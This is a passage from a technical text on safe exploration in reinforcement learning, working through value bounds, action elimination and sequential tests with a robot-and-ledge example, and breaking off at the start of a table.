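Subtracting a penalty for foresight from the agent's return tightens the bound. The penalty must average zero for any agent that cannot see the future, so that it does not lower the expected return of any real policy. A suitable penalty for crossing is the actual result minus the average result. This is 20 − (−4) = 24 when the crossing would succeed and −100 − (−4) = −96 when it would fail, and subtracting −96 adds 96 to the return. The average penalty is 0.8 × 24 − 0.2 × 96 = 0. With the penalty, crossing is worth −4 whether or not it would succeed, so foresight does not help and the best choice is to walk. The upper bound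 falls from 18 to exactly 10.

Computing a perfect charge requires the true values, which the designer is trying to find, but a rough charge also helps. With charges a quarter as large, a successful crossing is worth 14 after the charge, and the bound is 0.8 × 14 + 0.2 × 10 = 13.2. El Shar and Jiang restate a theorem that any charge of this kind gives a valid upper bound and that a charge built from Q* makes the bound exact. To bound the value of a single action, the designer fixes the first move and gives the agent foresight for everything after it.

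The method assumes that the designer has samples of the chance events and knows the rule that turns a state, an action and a chance event into the next state. Inventory control is a typical case because the rule for updating the stock is simple and only customer demand is random. El Shar and Jiang average their bounds over simulated futures, so the bounds are correct on average, but an estimate from a few simulations can fall on the wrong side of Q*.

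In a small worked example with two actions, the interval for the better action, whose true value was 0, narrowed from [−20, 20] to [−0.12, 0.07] after 281 steps. The interval for the worse action, whose true value was −1, was still [−5.56, 4.08], so the test could not remove it. The algorithm updates the bounds only for actions that the agent takes, and a learning agent takes bad actions less and less often. A designer who wants to prune before training therefore has to simulate the doubtful action on purpose.

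The simplified problem must also include the danger. If the designer assumes that the robot never slips, the ledge is worth up to 20 and is never pruned.

Another relaxation gives the agent knowledge of the true model. *Tree Exploration for Bayesian RL Exploration* (Dimitrakakis, 2018) considers an agent that assigns probabilities to different MDPs. Suppose p is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.3. A robot that knew which was true would earn 17.6 by crossing in the first case and 10 by walking in the second, an average of 13.8. A robot that always walks earns 10. The best learning strategy therefore averages between 10 and 13.8 per trip.

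These bounds apply to an average over the designer's beliefs, so the real-world value can fall outside them. For example, if p is actually 0.02, V* is 17.6, and treating 13.8 as an upper bound on the ledge could remove an optimal action. The upper bound usually also has to come from sampled models. By the inequality Dimitrakakis uses, if values span a range of 10, estimating the average to within 1 with 95% confidence takes 185 samples, and the program has to solve an MDP for each one.

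Tree search is another source of bounds. Barenboim and Indelman add bounds to existing search algorithms to prune actions during planning. These bounds are certain to hold if the planner knows the true probabilities. The margin of error shrinks to zero as the planner examines more futures, but it can be large until then. Suppose rewards lie between −10 and 10 and the planner keeps track of 90% of the remaining probability at each step. After ten steps it covers only 35% of the total probability, and the margin has grown to about 41. It can then prune an action only if the action's estimated value is more than 82 below that of the best alternative. If a catastrophe could bring a reward of −1,000 in a single step, the limit on rewards has to be 1,000 and the margin is a hundred times larger.

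### Bounds from a similar task

An agent often faces a task that resembles one somebody has already solved. If the designer can limit the difference between the two tasks, the old values give bounds on the new ones. Assume that both tasks have the same states, actions and discount factor. Let d be the largest difference in any reward and c the largest amount of probability that moves from some next states to others. Let H be the difference between the highest and lowest V* in the old task. Then no action value can change by more than

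D = (d + γcH)/(1 − γ)

The difference in rewards changes an action's value by at most d in one step. Moving a probability of c between next states changes their average value by at most cH. The values of the next states can also change by up to D, which adds at most γD after discounting. So D is at most d + γ(cH + D), and solving for D gives the formula.

With γ = 0.9, d = 0.1, c = 0.01 and H = 20, D is 2.8. The bounds on each action are its old value plus and minus 2.8, so the test removes any action whose gap in the old task was more than 5.6. With γ = 0.99, the same differences give a D of 29.8, which is larger than the range of old values, so the bounds are useless. The formula assumes that the largest difference occurs everywhere, so the designer can usually get tighter bounds by widening each old probability into an interval and running interval value iteration.

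Suppose other robots found a fall rate of 0.3 on a similar ledge nearby. If a geologist can guarantee that the two rates differ by at most 0.1, p is at least 0.2 and the robot can rule out the new ledge. If they could differ by 0.25, p could be as low as 0.05 and the robot can't rule it out. Sometimes a comparison in one direction is enough. If the new ledge is certainly no safer than the old one, its value is at most 20 − 120 × 0.3 = −16, so the robot can rule it out without a bound on how much worse it could be. No amount of data from the old ledge can establish any of these comparisons.

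The same idea applies to similar states within one task. Dean and colleagues group states that behave almost alike into blocks. For each block, they record the lowest and highest probability of moving to every other block. This produces an interval MDP with fewer states, and its bounds hold for every state in the original problem. They tried the method only on "toy" problems and considered the results weak evidence for larger ones.

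### Records of what other agents did

Records seem an obvious way to learn about a dangerous action, since somebody else has already taken the risk. A large archive of trips by earlier robots might show that the operator chose the ledge in 20% of them. Half of those crossings ended in a fall, so the average return from the ledge was −40. In the other 80%, the robot walked round and earned 10. These records seem to be enough to rule out the ledge.

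They may not, because the archive leaves out the battery charge. Perhaps operators chose the ledge, which is quicker, only when the battery was low, and a low battery made the robots unsteady. A robot with a full battery might cross safely. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) distinguishes between seeing and doing. The archive shows what happened when operators chose the ledge for their own reasons, but the designer needs to know what would happen if a robot from the same fleet crossed regardless of those reasons.

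How much can records establish if hidden causes might be at work? Scale the returns so that the worst is 0 and the best is 1. Let P(a) be the share of records in which the agent took action a, and m(a) the average return in those records. In the remaining share, 1 − P(a), nobody knows what a would have achieved, and it could be anything from 0 to 1. The bounds are therefore

L(a) = P(a)m(a) and U(a) = P(a)m(a) + 1 − P(a)

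For any two different actions a and b, it follows that

U(b) ≥ 1 − P(b) ≥ P(a) ≥ L(a)

The first step drops P(b)m(b), which cannot be negative. The second holds because the two shares cannot add up to more than 1, and the last because m(a) is at most 1. So U(b) is never below L(a), and the test can never remove an action using such records alone, however many there are. Scaling the total return in the same way extends the result to tasks with many steps.

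Pruning from records therefore always requires a further assumption. In the original units, the archive puts the ledge between −88 and 8 and walking round between −12 and 12. Several assumptions would be enough to remove the ledge:

| Assumption | Upper bound, ledge | Lower bound, walking round | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | −12 | Ledge survives |
| Walking round is worth 10 for any robot | 8 | 10 | Ledge removed |
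| Operators sent their steadiest robots over the ledge | −40 | −12 | Ledge removed |
| No hidden cause affects both the choice and the result | −40 | 10 | Ledge removed |
| Two otherwise identical depots had opposite habits | −34 | −1 | Ledge removed |

Knowing the value of walking round is enough because the records let us calculate the minimum share of robots that would fall from the ledge. If the whole fleet had taken the ledge, and every robot that walked round had crossed it safely, 10% would still have fallen, which is more than the threshold of 1/12.

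If operators sent only their steadiest robots over the ledge, the others would have done no better than the −40 in the records. This assumption allows for a hidden cause but fixes the direction of its effect. The low-battery explanation assumes the opposite direction, and the records are consistent with both.

The last row needs records from two depots. Suppose operators at the first use the ledge on 90% of trips, operators at the second walk round on 90%, and the returns on each route are the same as before. If the depots differ only in these habits, the designer can take the upper bound for the ledge from the first and the lower bound for walking round from the second. The proof above no longer applies, because the two shares come from different groups and can add up to more than 1.

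Bareinboim and colleagues express such assumptions as a causal diagram, in which arrows show which variables affect which others. They also describe how an agent can learn from records with hidden causes before it runs its own experiments. But a designer needs to know how the operators made their decisions to draw the diagram, and can't learn this from the archive alone.

### Checking a bound without trusting its source

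Bounds can come from a neural network, an old task or an expert's guess. If the designer has a model, there is a way to check them that does not depend on where they came from. Suppose that for every state and action

U(s,a) ≥ R(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) max_b U(s′,b)

If the Bellman update never raises U, then U is an upper bound on Q* everywhere. The update preserves order, which means that lower inputs never produce higher outputs. So if the first update does not raise any value, later updates cannot either. With a discount factor below 1, the repeated updates converge to Q*. Since they never raise any value, U must be at or above Q*. By the same argument, L is a valid lower bound if updating never lowers it. With a set of models, the designer uses the optimistic update for U and the pessimistic one for L.

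Suppose the delivery robot has its original breakdown chance of one half. Someone proposes upper bounds of 9 for driving at either speed and −5 for repair, and lower bounds of 7.5 for driving slowly, 0 for driving fast and −7 for repair.

| Action | Proposed U | Updated U | Proposed L | Updated L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving slowly | 9 | 8.5 | 7.5 | 7.75 |
| Driving fast | 9 | 6 | 0 | 5.125 |
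| Repair | −5 | −5.5 | −7 | −6.25 |

No upper bound rose and no lower bound fell in the update, so both sets of proposed bounds are valid. The updated bounds are also valid, and tighter. The proposed bounds could not rule out driving fast, but after one update driving fast is worth at most 6 and driving slowly at least 7.75, so the designer can prune driving fast without solving the MDP.

A bound can fail the check and still be correct. An upper bound of 20 for both ways of driving and −5 for repair is above the true values, but it fails because the update for repair is −10 + 0.5 × 20 = 0, which is above −5. Raising the bound for repair to 0 fixes this.

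The condition must hold for every action in every state, which is a serious limitation in large problems. Testing a million random states does not prove the bounds for the rest. It does not prove them for the tested states either, because their values depend on states that the agent may reach later.

Some planning programs now rely on this kind of check. Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019), in *Optimistic Value Iteration*, run ordinary value iteration to get a lower bound, guess an upper bound from the result and prove that the guess is correct. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) uses the same strategy for sets of models. The proof is necessary because many programs stop when the values barely change, a rule that *Certificates for Probabilistic Pushdown Automata via Optimistic Value Iteration* (2023) describes as formally unsound. For example, an agent that earns 0.001 at every step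 with γ = 0.9999 has a discounted return of 10. Value iteration from zero changes the estimate by only 0.001 in its first step, so a program that stopped there would underestimate the return by almost 10.

### If the true model is outside the set

The check uses the model to update the bounds, so it cannot detect errors in the model. If the true MDP lies outside the designer's set, pruning with bounds that pass the check can still remove an optimal action.

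A small error in a bound does not always change the decision. When the engineer puts p between 0.2 and 0.6, the upper bound on the ledge is 14 below the value of walking round. Each error of 0.01 in p changes the value of the ledge by 1.2, so her lower limit could be too high by almost 0.12 before the decision became wrong. Designers could report this margin for every action they remove. A second inspection is worthwhile for an action that fails the test by 0.1, but probably not for one that fails by 50.

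An agent can correct a wrong probability interval if it keeps collecting data. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022) describes a method that updates these intervals from experience. If the observed frequency falls outside the current interval, the method moves the interval towards the data, which eventually corrects an interval that misses the true probability. But this works only for actions the agent still takes, so it cannot correct an overly pessimistic estimate of a ledge that the robot has already pruned.

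Errors about the surviving actions are easier to notice and can be more harmful. Suppose the path round the ravine floods and walking is really worth −60, while the ledge is worth −4 as the engineer said. The robot has ruled out the better route and has to take the worse one on every trip. Its returns will soon show that the lower bound of 10 was wrong. The engineer should then restore the ledge, along with every other action whose removal relied on the value of the path, and repeat the tests. Bellman updates pass values from state to state, so some of those actions may be in states far from the ravine. If the designer has declared a transition impossible, as the Frozen Lake model did for moves between squares that do not touch, seeing it happen even once proves that the true model was never in the set.

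## Learning the bounds from the agent's own trials

An agent with no inspection report, old task or archive to draw on can still learn bounds by acting. It tries each action repeatedly, averages the returns and puts an interval around the average to allow for sampling error. Once the intervals are narrow enough, the pruning test works as before. But the agent has to take a bad action many times before it can rule it out, and if the action is dangerous, each extra trial adds to the expected harm.

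### A confidence interval for one action

Suppose the robot crosses the ledge n times and averages the returns. Each return lies between −100 and 20, a range W of 120. Even-Dar and colleagues build their bounds on Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any independent samples with a limited range. The chance that the true value exceeds the average by e or more is at most exp(−2ne²/W²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for e gives the margin

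e = W √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

The average plus this margin is an upper bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Subtracting the margin instead gives a lower bound with the same guarantee.

If δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3. After 8 crossings with 2 falls, the average is −10 and the margin is 52. The upper bound is then 42, which is useless because no crossing can return more than 20. After 32 crossings with 10 falls, the average is −17.5, the margin is 26 and the upper bound is 8.5. This is less than the 10 that walking round is worth, so the robot can prune the ledge.

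Halving the margin takes four times as many trials, but raising the confidence from 95% to 99.5% (cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.005) takes only 77% more. The inequality assumes that p stays the same from one crossing to the next, so it would not hold for a ledge that crumbles with use.

### Successive elimination

The simplest learning problem has a single state, and the agent chooses among the same k actions again and again. Researchers call this a multi-armed bandit, after the slot machine, and they call the actions arms. For returns between 0 and 1, the successive elimination algorithm of Even-Dar and colleagues repeats three steps, where t is the number of the round:

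1. Try every surviving action once and update its average.
2. Calculate the radius r(t) = √(ln(ckt²/δ)/t), where c is a constant greater than 4.
3. Remove every action whose average is at least 2r(t) below the best average.

The algorithm stops when one action is left.

The factor kt² appears because the learner checks every action after every round, and each check could be wrong. The algorithm therefore divides δ among the checks. The chance that a particular average is off by r(t) or more in round t is at most 2δ/(ckt²). The sum of 1/t² over all rounds is less than 1.65, so the chance of any error is below δ/k for one action and below δ for all k actions together.

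In the other runs, at least 95% of them if δ is 0.05, every average stays within r(t) of its action's true value. The best action's average is then less than r(t) below its true value, and every other average is less than r(t) above that same value. No other average can therefore exceed the best action's average by 2r(t) or more, so the best action is never pruned.

The algorithm eliminates a suboptimal action at the latest when the radius has shrunk to a quarter of that action's gap. The number of trials this takes grows roughly with 1/gap². With ten actions, δ = 0.05 and c = 5, an action with a gap of 0.5 typically lasts about 290 rounds, and one with a gap of 0.1 lasts about 10,100. Eliminating the worst actions first is good for safety, but until a dangerous action is eliminated, the algorithm tries it exactly as often as the best one.

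If two actions tie for best, the algorithm never eliminates either and runs forever. Even-Dar and colleagues suggest stopping once the learner has tried each surviving action often enough to be confident of a nearly optimal choice. Their faster method, median elimination, discards the half of the actions that has performed worse in each round. It needs on the order of (k/ε²) ln(1/δ) trials to find an action within ε of the best. But it aims only to keep some nearly optimal action, so it can discard the optimal one and lacks the property that makes pruning attractive.

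### From one state to many

In an MDP, the agent also has to learn where its actions lead. The model-based algorithm of Even-Dar and colleagues counts how often each action led to each next state. It uses these frequencies, P̂, and the average rewards, R̂, as a model and solves two versions of the Bellman equation:

U(s,a) = R̂(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P̂(s′|s,a) max_b U(s′,b) + e(s,a)

L(s,a) = R̂(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P̂(s′|s,a) max_b L(s′,b) − e(s,a)

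The margin is

e(s,a) = Vmax √(ln(ct²|S||A|/δ) / N(s,a))

Here Vmax is the largest possible return, N(s,a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s, t is the total number of steps so far, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. At each step, the agent takes any surviving action, recalculates the bounds and applies the pruning test. It stops when the interval of every surviving action is narrow enough for the tolerated loss.

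The next-state values in U come from the same data as the frequencies, and Hoeffding's inequality does not cover that case. To prove that the bounds hold, Even-Dar and colleagues therefore first replace the learned values with V*, which does not depend on the data. With high probability, the right-hand side of the first equation is then at or above Q*. Further updates from that point can only raise it, for the same reason that a proposed upper bound is valid if a Bellman update never raises it, so the solution U is also at or above Q*. The logarithm in the margin divides δ among all states, actions and times, so all the bounds hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ.

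The 2003 version of the work, Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour's *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for Reinforcement Learning*, omits the t² in the margin. Without it, the bounds hold with the stated probability at any one time, but the agent applies the test at every step, so they need to hold at all steps at once. The 2006 version added the term.

The guarantee on the final policy also holds only if the algorithm stops. An agent that may take any action that hasn't been pruned could keep revisiting one part of the environment. The intervals elsewhere would then never narrow, and the algorithm would run forever without returning a policy.

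The margins also add up over time, because each bound includes the margins of later steps. If the agent has tried every action equally often, the total margin on each side is e/(1 − γ). In an MDP with 20 states, 50 actions, rewards between 0 and 1, and γ = 0.9, no return can exceed 10. With δ = 0.05 and c = 5, an action with a gap of 5 in this MDP would typically be pruned only after about 76,500 trials in its state. The agent would have to try every surviving action about a billion times in every state to bring every interval below 0.05, the width required for a tolerated loss of 1.

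The model-free algorithm keeps two tables of estimates, one upper and one lower. After the n-th trial of an action, it moves the upper estimate 1/n of the way towards the sum of the observed reward, the discounted upper value of the next state and a bonus. It updates the lower estimate in the same way but subtracts the bonus. This takes about as much memory as ordinary Q-learning. Even-Dar and colleagues prove that these bounds also hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ.

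### How many samples pruning saved

Even-Dar and colleagues tested the model-free algorithm on four problems. In the first, a program decides whether to accept each arriving data packet, worth 1, 20 or 150, into a buffer that holds five. They compared pruning with ε-greedy Q-learning at the best-performing ε, 10%, and ran each method 15 times. In the other three problems, both methods chose actions uniformly at random, the pruning method from the surviving actions and Q-learning from all actions.

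| Problem | Size | Result with pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Packet queue, γ = 0.99 | Buffer for 5 packets | 85% of the optimal value, against about 70% |
| Random MDP, each action leads to 3 states | 20 states, 50 actions | About half the samples for the same precision |
| Random MDP, actions can lead to any state | 20 states, 50 actions | About 40% fewer samples |
| Howard's car-replacement problem | 40 states, 41 actions | A clear improvement, with no figure given |

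The results on the queue also varied much less from run to run. The savings in samples are large for a method that adds little computation, but less impressive as a reduction in harm, because half the samples is still a lot. The runs on random MDPs lasted up to 20 million samples, or 20,000 for each action in each state if the agent spread them evenly.

The theory's limit of δ on the chance of removing an optimal action does not apply to the queue runs. The theory starts the upper and lower estimates very far apart to ensure that they enclose Q* from the beginning. In a footnote, Even-Dar and colleagues explain that they were interested in short-term results, so they started the estimates close together and allowed elimination only after a period of exploration. The runs also used a fixed step size, whereas the proof requires steps of 1/n.

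Delaying elimination makes sense when samples are easy to collect and early estimates are poor. It suits safe exploration poorly, because the agent keeps every action available when it knows least. None of the experiments involved danger, however, and the worst an agent could do was turn away a valuable packet or keep a car too long.

### How many falls it takes

On the ledge we can count the harm directly. Suppose p is 0.3, so the ledge is worth −16, and the robot already knows that walking round is worth 10. It can prune the ledge once the margin is smaller than the gap of 26. With δ = 0.05, this takes

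n = (120/26)² × 3/2 ≈ 32 crossings

and about 10 of them end in a fall. Half the time the robot will have had fewer falls than that and will need to go on.

Even this figure is optimistic, because it holds only if the robot fixes the number of crossings in advance and checks once. If the robot checks after every crossing and divides δ among the checks in proportion to 1/t², it needs about 143 crossings and falls about 43 times. Successive elimination with c = 5 would take about 1,700 crossings and more than 500 falls, because it also treats the value of walking as unknown and uses a wider interval than Hoeffding's inequality requires.

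One might expect a worse fall to settle the matter sooner, since it makes the ledge less valuable. It does increase the gap, but it also widens the range of returns, and the margin grows with the range. The ledge is worth 20 − pW, so the gap is pW − 10, and the expected number of falls before pruning is

pn = p ln(1/δ) / (2(p − 10/W)²)

As the penalty for a fall grows, 10/W shrinks to zero and the expected number of falls tends to ln(1/δ)/(2p), which is 5 at p = 0.3. The robot falls 5.3 times on average if a fall returns −1,000, and 5.0 times if it returns −10,000. Making a fall a hundred times worse halves the number of falls and multiplies the total damage by about fifty.

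Hoeffding's inequality is looser than necessary here because it allows for any distribution of returns between −100 and 20. The robot knows that only two returns are possible, so it only has to establish that p is above 1/12. If p were exactly 1/12, the chance of 10 or more falls in 32 crossings would be about 0.02%, far below the permitted 5%. An exact calculation shows that 6 falls would be enough.

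With few crossings the difference is greater still. If p is at most 1/12, the robot has up to an 8.3% chance of falling on a single crossing, so one fall in one try is not enough to reject, at the 5% level, the hypothesis that the ledge is harmless. Two falls in two tries are enough, because their probability is at most 1/144, or 0.7%. But at p = 0.3 the robot falls on both of its first two crossings only 9% of the time. Otherwise it must either keep crossing or leave the question open.

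How much could a better test save? Assume that it must eventually prune the ledge if p is 0.3, and that it may ever do so with a probability of at most δ if p is 1/12. Compare how likely the observed crossings are under the two values. On average, each crossing raises the logarithm of this ratio by

0.3 ln(0.3 ÷ 1/12) + 0.7 ln(0.7 ÷ 11/12) ≈ 0.196

A standard argument from sequential statistics shows that the logarithm must reach ln(1/δ) on average before the test stops. Any such test therefore needs at least 3/0.196, or about 15 crossings, with an average of 4.6 falls. The same calculation for other values of p shows where most of the harm occurs:

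| Chance of a fall, p | Gap of the ledge | Crossings with one Hoeffding check | Falls in those crossings | Fewest falls for any such test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 5,393 | 539 | 174 |
| 0.2 | 14 | 111 | 22 | 9 |
| 0.3 | 26 | 32 | 10 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 9 | 4 | 2.5 |

The least dangerous ledge in the table causes the most falls before the robot can rule it out, because its value is close to that of walking round. The robot could accept a small loss and stop testing, but then it might keep using a route on which it falls one time in ten.

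Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *The Sample Complexity of Exploration in the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, proved a general lower limit on the number of trials a learner needs. Whatever rule it uses to choose its trials, there are bandits with k actions on which it needs on the order of (k/ε²) ln(1/δ) trials on average to find an action within ε of the best with probability 1 − δ. In their proof, one action succeeds slightly more than half the time and the others exactly half the time. The learner has to test each of the others long enough to rule out that it is better still. Median elimination matches this limit up to a constant factor, so another rule can improve on it by more than that only on easier problems.

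Even-Dar and colleagues extend the limit to MDPs and find that the number of trials must grow with |S||A|/((1 − γ)²ε²). This holds even if the learner can sample any state at will, as in a simulator. For tasks with H steps per episode, *Closing the Log Gap* (2026) cites a corresponding limit of H³|S||A| ln(1/δ)/ε² episodes and notes that the best known methods for identifying a good policy still exceed it by logarithmic factors.

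One fall can be enough to prune the crossing if falling is bad enough. If a fall returns −180 or less, crossing is worthwhile only if p is below 5%, so a fall on the first crossing rejects, at the 5% level, the hypothesis that crossing is worthwhile. Without another source of information, the robot has to fall at least once to learn that the ledge is dangerous, because a perfectly safe ledge also produces a record without falls. A rule that pruned on such a record would always remove a safe ledge.

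### What newer gap-dependent bounds improve

Limits such as that of Mannor and Tsitsiklis apply to the hardest problems of a given size. Much recent work is on gap-dependent bounds, which are lower when most actions are clearly bad. Many of these bounds are on regret, the total return a learner loses over a run compared with an optimal policy. In episodic tasks, the expected regret is the sum, over every action in every state and step, of the action's gap times the expected number of times the learner tries it. This holds for any learner, as Zhang, Zheng and Xue (2025) point out in *Q-Learning with Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Regret*. A bound on regret therefore also limits how often the learner takes each bad action.

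Earlier bounds for many model-free methods grew with |S||A| divided by the smallest gap anywhere in the problem, so one close decision raised the estimate for every action. Zhang and colleagues replace this with a sum that uses each suboptimal action's own gap, plus a term for the optimal actions. Suppose 1,000 state-action pairs include 20 optimal ones, 979 with a gap of 0.5 and one with a gap of 0.01. Ignoring horizon and logarithmic factors, the old bound is 100,000 and the new one is about 4,100.

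This is a better analysis of an algorithm from 2018, so an agent that runs the algorithm will take exactly as many bad actions as before. Zhang and colleagues also corrected AMB, an earlier method that maintains both upper and lower bounds. They found that it cut off some of its value updates improperly and that its proof applied a concentration inequality to quantities that did not meet the inequality's conditions. Their repaired version has a valid proof and learned better in their experiments. AMB explores by choosing the action with the widest interval between its bounds, so a robot that already knows the value of walking round would always choose the ledge.

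Other results, such as *Sharp Gap-Dependent Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs* (2025), combine gaps with the amount of randomness in the environment. A learner needs fewer samples to estimate a value that hardly fluctuates. A rare catastrophe adds a great deal of variance, so the learner needs more samples.

Some methods remove actions explicitly. EPRL, introduced in 2022, does so in MDPs where every action has a fixed result. According to *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes* (2026), the number of samples EPRL needs grows with the sum of 1/gap² over the suboptimal actions that the agent can reach, which is optimal up to a factor of order H². Moca, short for Monte Carlo action elimination, also handles random transitions. *On-line Learning in Tree MDPs by Treating Policies as Bandit Arms* (2026) reviews a proof by Moca's designers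 that optimistic learners, which favour actions with high upper bounds, cannot reach the lowest possible sample count in some MDPs. Reaching it takes more aggressive exploration, so the method that needs the fewest samples may not be the safest.

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, explains that these sample counts also depend on how easily the agent can reach a state. If no policy visits a state often, a close decision there adds little to the total, because it hardly affects the expected return. Saving those samples is reasonable if only the average return matters. But a designer worried about rare disasters may care most about those states, and a learner that leaves them unresolved has not pruned any actions there.

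In each phase, the elimination method in *Learning Markov Decision Processes under Fully Bandit Feedback* (2026) tests policies built from the surviving actions, then shrinks the set enough to halve the possible loss from any remaining policy. Safe exploration needs such a bound on every surviving policy, but this one is large, at about (|A|k)^H times the error of the current phase, where k is now the number of states at each step. With two actions, five states per step and ten steps, that factor is ten billion.

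Permanent removal can also fail if the available actions change. *Tighter Regret Bounds for Contextual Action-Set Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) studies agents whose options differ from one episode to the next, such as a robot arm that temporarily loses the use of a joint. An action that is inferior in one episode may be the best one available in another. The paper's algorithm therefore keeps estimates for all actions and chooses among those available. Its regret bound limits the influence of very small gaps that appear only in rare episodes.

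None of these results brings the number of trials down to a constant for learners that run indefinitely. *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) proves that, in a class of MDPs with a simple linear structure, every learner faces some problem on which its expected regret grows with the logarithm of the number of episodes. Boone, Kone and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards instance-dependent regret optimality in Episodic MDPs with Posterior Sampling* that episodic MDPs still lack tractable methods that are optimal for each individual problem. Their own method follows a fixed reference policy whenever it explores, so the designer knows in advance how the agent will behave in those episodes, but the episodes provide information only about the actions that policy takes.

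### Detecting unsafe actions in finite time

An agent can learn that an action is unsafe without knowing its return. In *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) give the agent a separate signal that shows after each action whether damage has occurred. They argue that sorting actions into safe and unsafe is easier than finding the best one, because the agent does not have to estimate small differences in value.

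In the strictest version, an action is unsafe if it has any chance of causing damage, and the agent drops an action the first time it causes damage. This rule never discards a safe action. If an unsafe action causes damage with probability p, the agent takes it 1/p times on average before dropping it. The agent would cross the ledge an average of 3.3 times at p = 0.3 and 100 times at p = 0.01, falling exactly once in each case. The rule would drop the ledge even at p = 0.01, where it is worth 18.8 and is optimal.

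An agent finds every unsafe action in a finite time on average, as long as it keeps trying all the actions it hasn't ruled out. With ten actions, one of which causes damage 1% of the time, an agent that chooses uniformly at random takes an average of 1,000 rounds to find the unsafe one. Castellano and colleagues' simplified formula for the general case gives 724 here, which is too low. Their proof uses ln(M + 1) as an upper bound on the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M, where M is the number of unsafe actions, but the sum is larger than that. Replacing ln(M + 1) with 1 + ln M fixes the formula and doesn't change the conclusion.

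If the designer accepts a small damage rate, a single accident is no longer enough to rule out an action. The agent instead runs a sequential test for each action, based on work by the statistician Abraham Wald. The designer chooses a damage rate μ that counts as too high and a lower rate μ₀ that counts as acceptable. The agent keeps a score for each action, adding ln(μ/μ₀) after a trial that causes damage and subtracting ln((1 − μ₀)/(1 − μ)) after a harmless one. When the score reaches ln(1/δ), the agent drops the action.

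For the ledge, let μ₀ be 1/12 and μ be 0.3. With δ = 0.05, each fall adds 1.28 to the score, each safe crossing subtracts 0.27, and the robot drops the ledge when the score reaches 3. Three falls in a row are enough but two are not, because the threshold is set high enough to let the robot check after every crossing. If p is 0.3, the robot drops the ledge after 15 to 22 crossings on average, including about 5 to 7 falls. This is close to the minimum of 4.6 falls and far fewer than the 43 that Hoeffding's inequality required under the same conditions.

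The published bound on the length of this test, 16.3 crossings for the ledge, also needs a correction because it leaves out how far the last fall can carry the score past the threshold. When μ₀ is close to zero, the formula gives a value close to 1, but the test cannot end before the first accident, which takes 1/p trials on average. Adding one upward step of the score to ln(1/δ) in the formula gives a valid bound, the 22 crossings used above.

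In exchange for quick detection, the agent also discards some safe actions. For each action with an acceptable damage rate, the probability that the test wrongly discards it is at most δ. This limit applies to each action separately, whereas Even-Dar and colleagues' δ covers the whole run. With 500 acceptable actions and δ = 0.05, the agent could discard 25 of them on average, possibly including the best action. The test gives no guarantee for actions with damage rates between μ₀ and μ.

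Castellano and colleagues simulated this trade-off with 1,000 actions whose damage rates were spread evenly between 0 and 20%, treating anything above 10% as unsafe. With a more tolerant test or a wider gap between the two rates, the agent took unsafe actions fewer times but kept fewer of the safe ones.

In an MDP, an action may cause no damage itself but lead to a state from which damage is unavoidable. The strict version of the method therefore marks an action as unsafe if it causes damage or leads to a state where every action is already marked unsafe. The expected number of samples needed to find all unsafe actions is finite, but it grows with the number of states and actions, the delay before damage appears, and the rarity of the rarest transition. Two one-in-a-million events can therefore make the search extremely long, even if everything else is simple.

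In a simulation, a robot learned in this way to label the moves that would make it hit a wall or an obstacle in a square room. An agent that then used these labels while learning to reach a goal succeeded in all 100 test runs at each stage of training. Ordinary Q-learning succeeded in only 49 runs after both 20,000 and 50,000 episodes. But this comparison leaves out the collisions that occurred while the robot was learning the labels, which took two million episodes. Each of those episodes lasted until the robot collided or had taken 100 steps.

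Later work, such as *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026), also limits the total violation during learning without requiring it to be zero. Castellano and colleagues state that a learner without a model cannot avoid unsafe events during training.

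## Actions that cannot be tried even once

A robot that drops an action only after an accident must have at least one accident, and the statistical tests in the previous section usually need several. These methods are no use when a single accident, such as a fall from a ledge, would destroy the robot or kill a bystander. The designer then has to decide whether to allow the robot onto the ledge before it first steps there.

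### Two worlds with the same history

Suppose the robot has always walked round the ravine and received a return of 10 each time. In one world the ledge is solid, so p is 0 and crossing is worth 20. In another world it collapses under any weight, so p is 1 and crossing is worth −100. The robot has never touched the ledge, so its experience is the same in both worlds.

Let x be the probability that the robot ever steps onto the ledge in the solid world. Until it does, it receives the same observations and rewards as it would in the collapsing world. Any rule that relies only on the robot's own experience must therefore make the same choices with the same probabilities, and the robot steps onto the collapsing ledge with probability x too. It finds the best route in the solid world with a probability of at most x, and it falls in the collapsing world with a probability of exactly x. It follows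 that

chance of finding the optimum in the solid world ≤ chance of a catastrophe in the collapsing world

Suppose a ledge is solid and the best route in one world but collapses in another, and a robot can't tell the two worlds apart until it steps on the ledge. If the robot has a 95% chance of discovering the good ledge in the first world, it has at least a 95% chance of falling in the second. If its rule prunes the ledge in the second world, it also prunes it in the first. This is true of any rule that depends only on experience, even a cleverer or randomized one.

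*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls its version of this problem "Heaven or Hell": one action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. The paper groups existing theory by the assumption it adds to avoid the problem. Most of it assumes that the agent can recover from any error, for example because someone regularly resets it to its starting state. Under that assumption, a fall from the ledge would ruin only one of the robot's trips.

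Some theoretical work makes the same assumption implicitly, by comparing the agent only with the best policy from its current state. By this measure, a robot at the bottom of the ravine counts as a success, because all of its remaining actions are equally bad.

If errors are permanent, the designer has to add something else:

| Escape | What it assumes | What the robot needs at the ledge |
|---|---|---|
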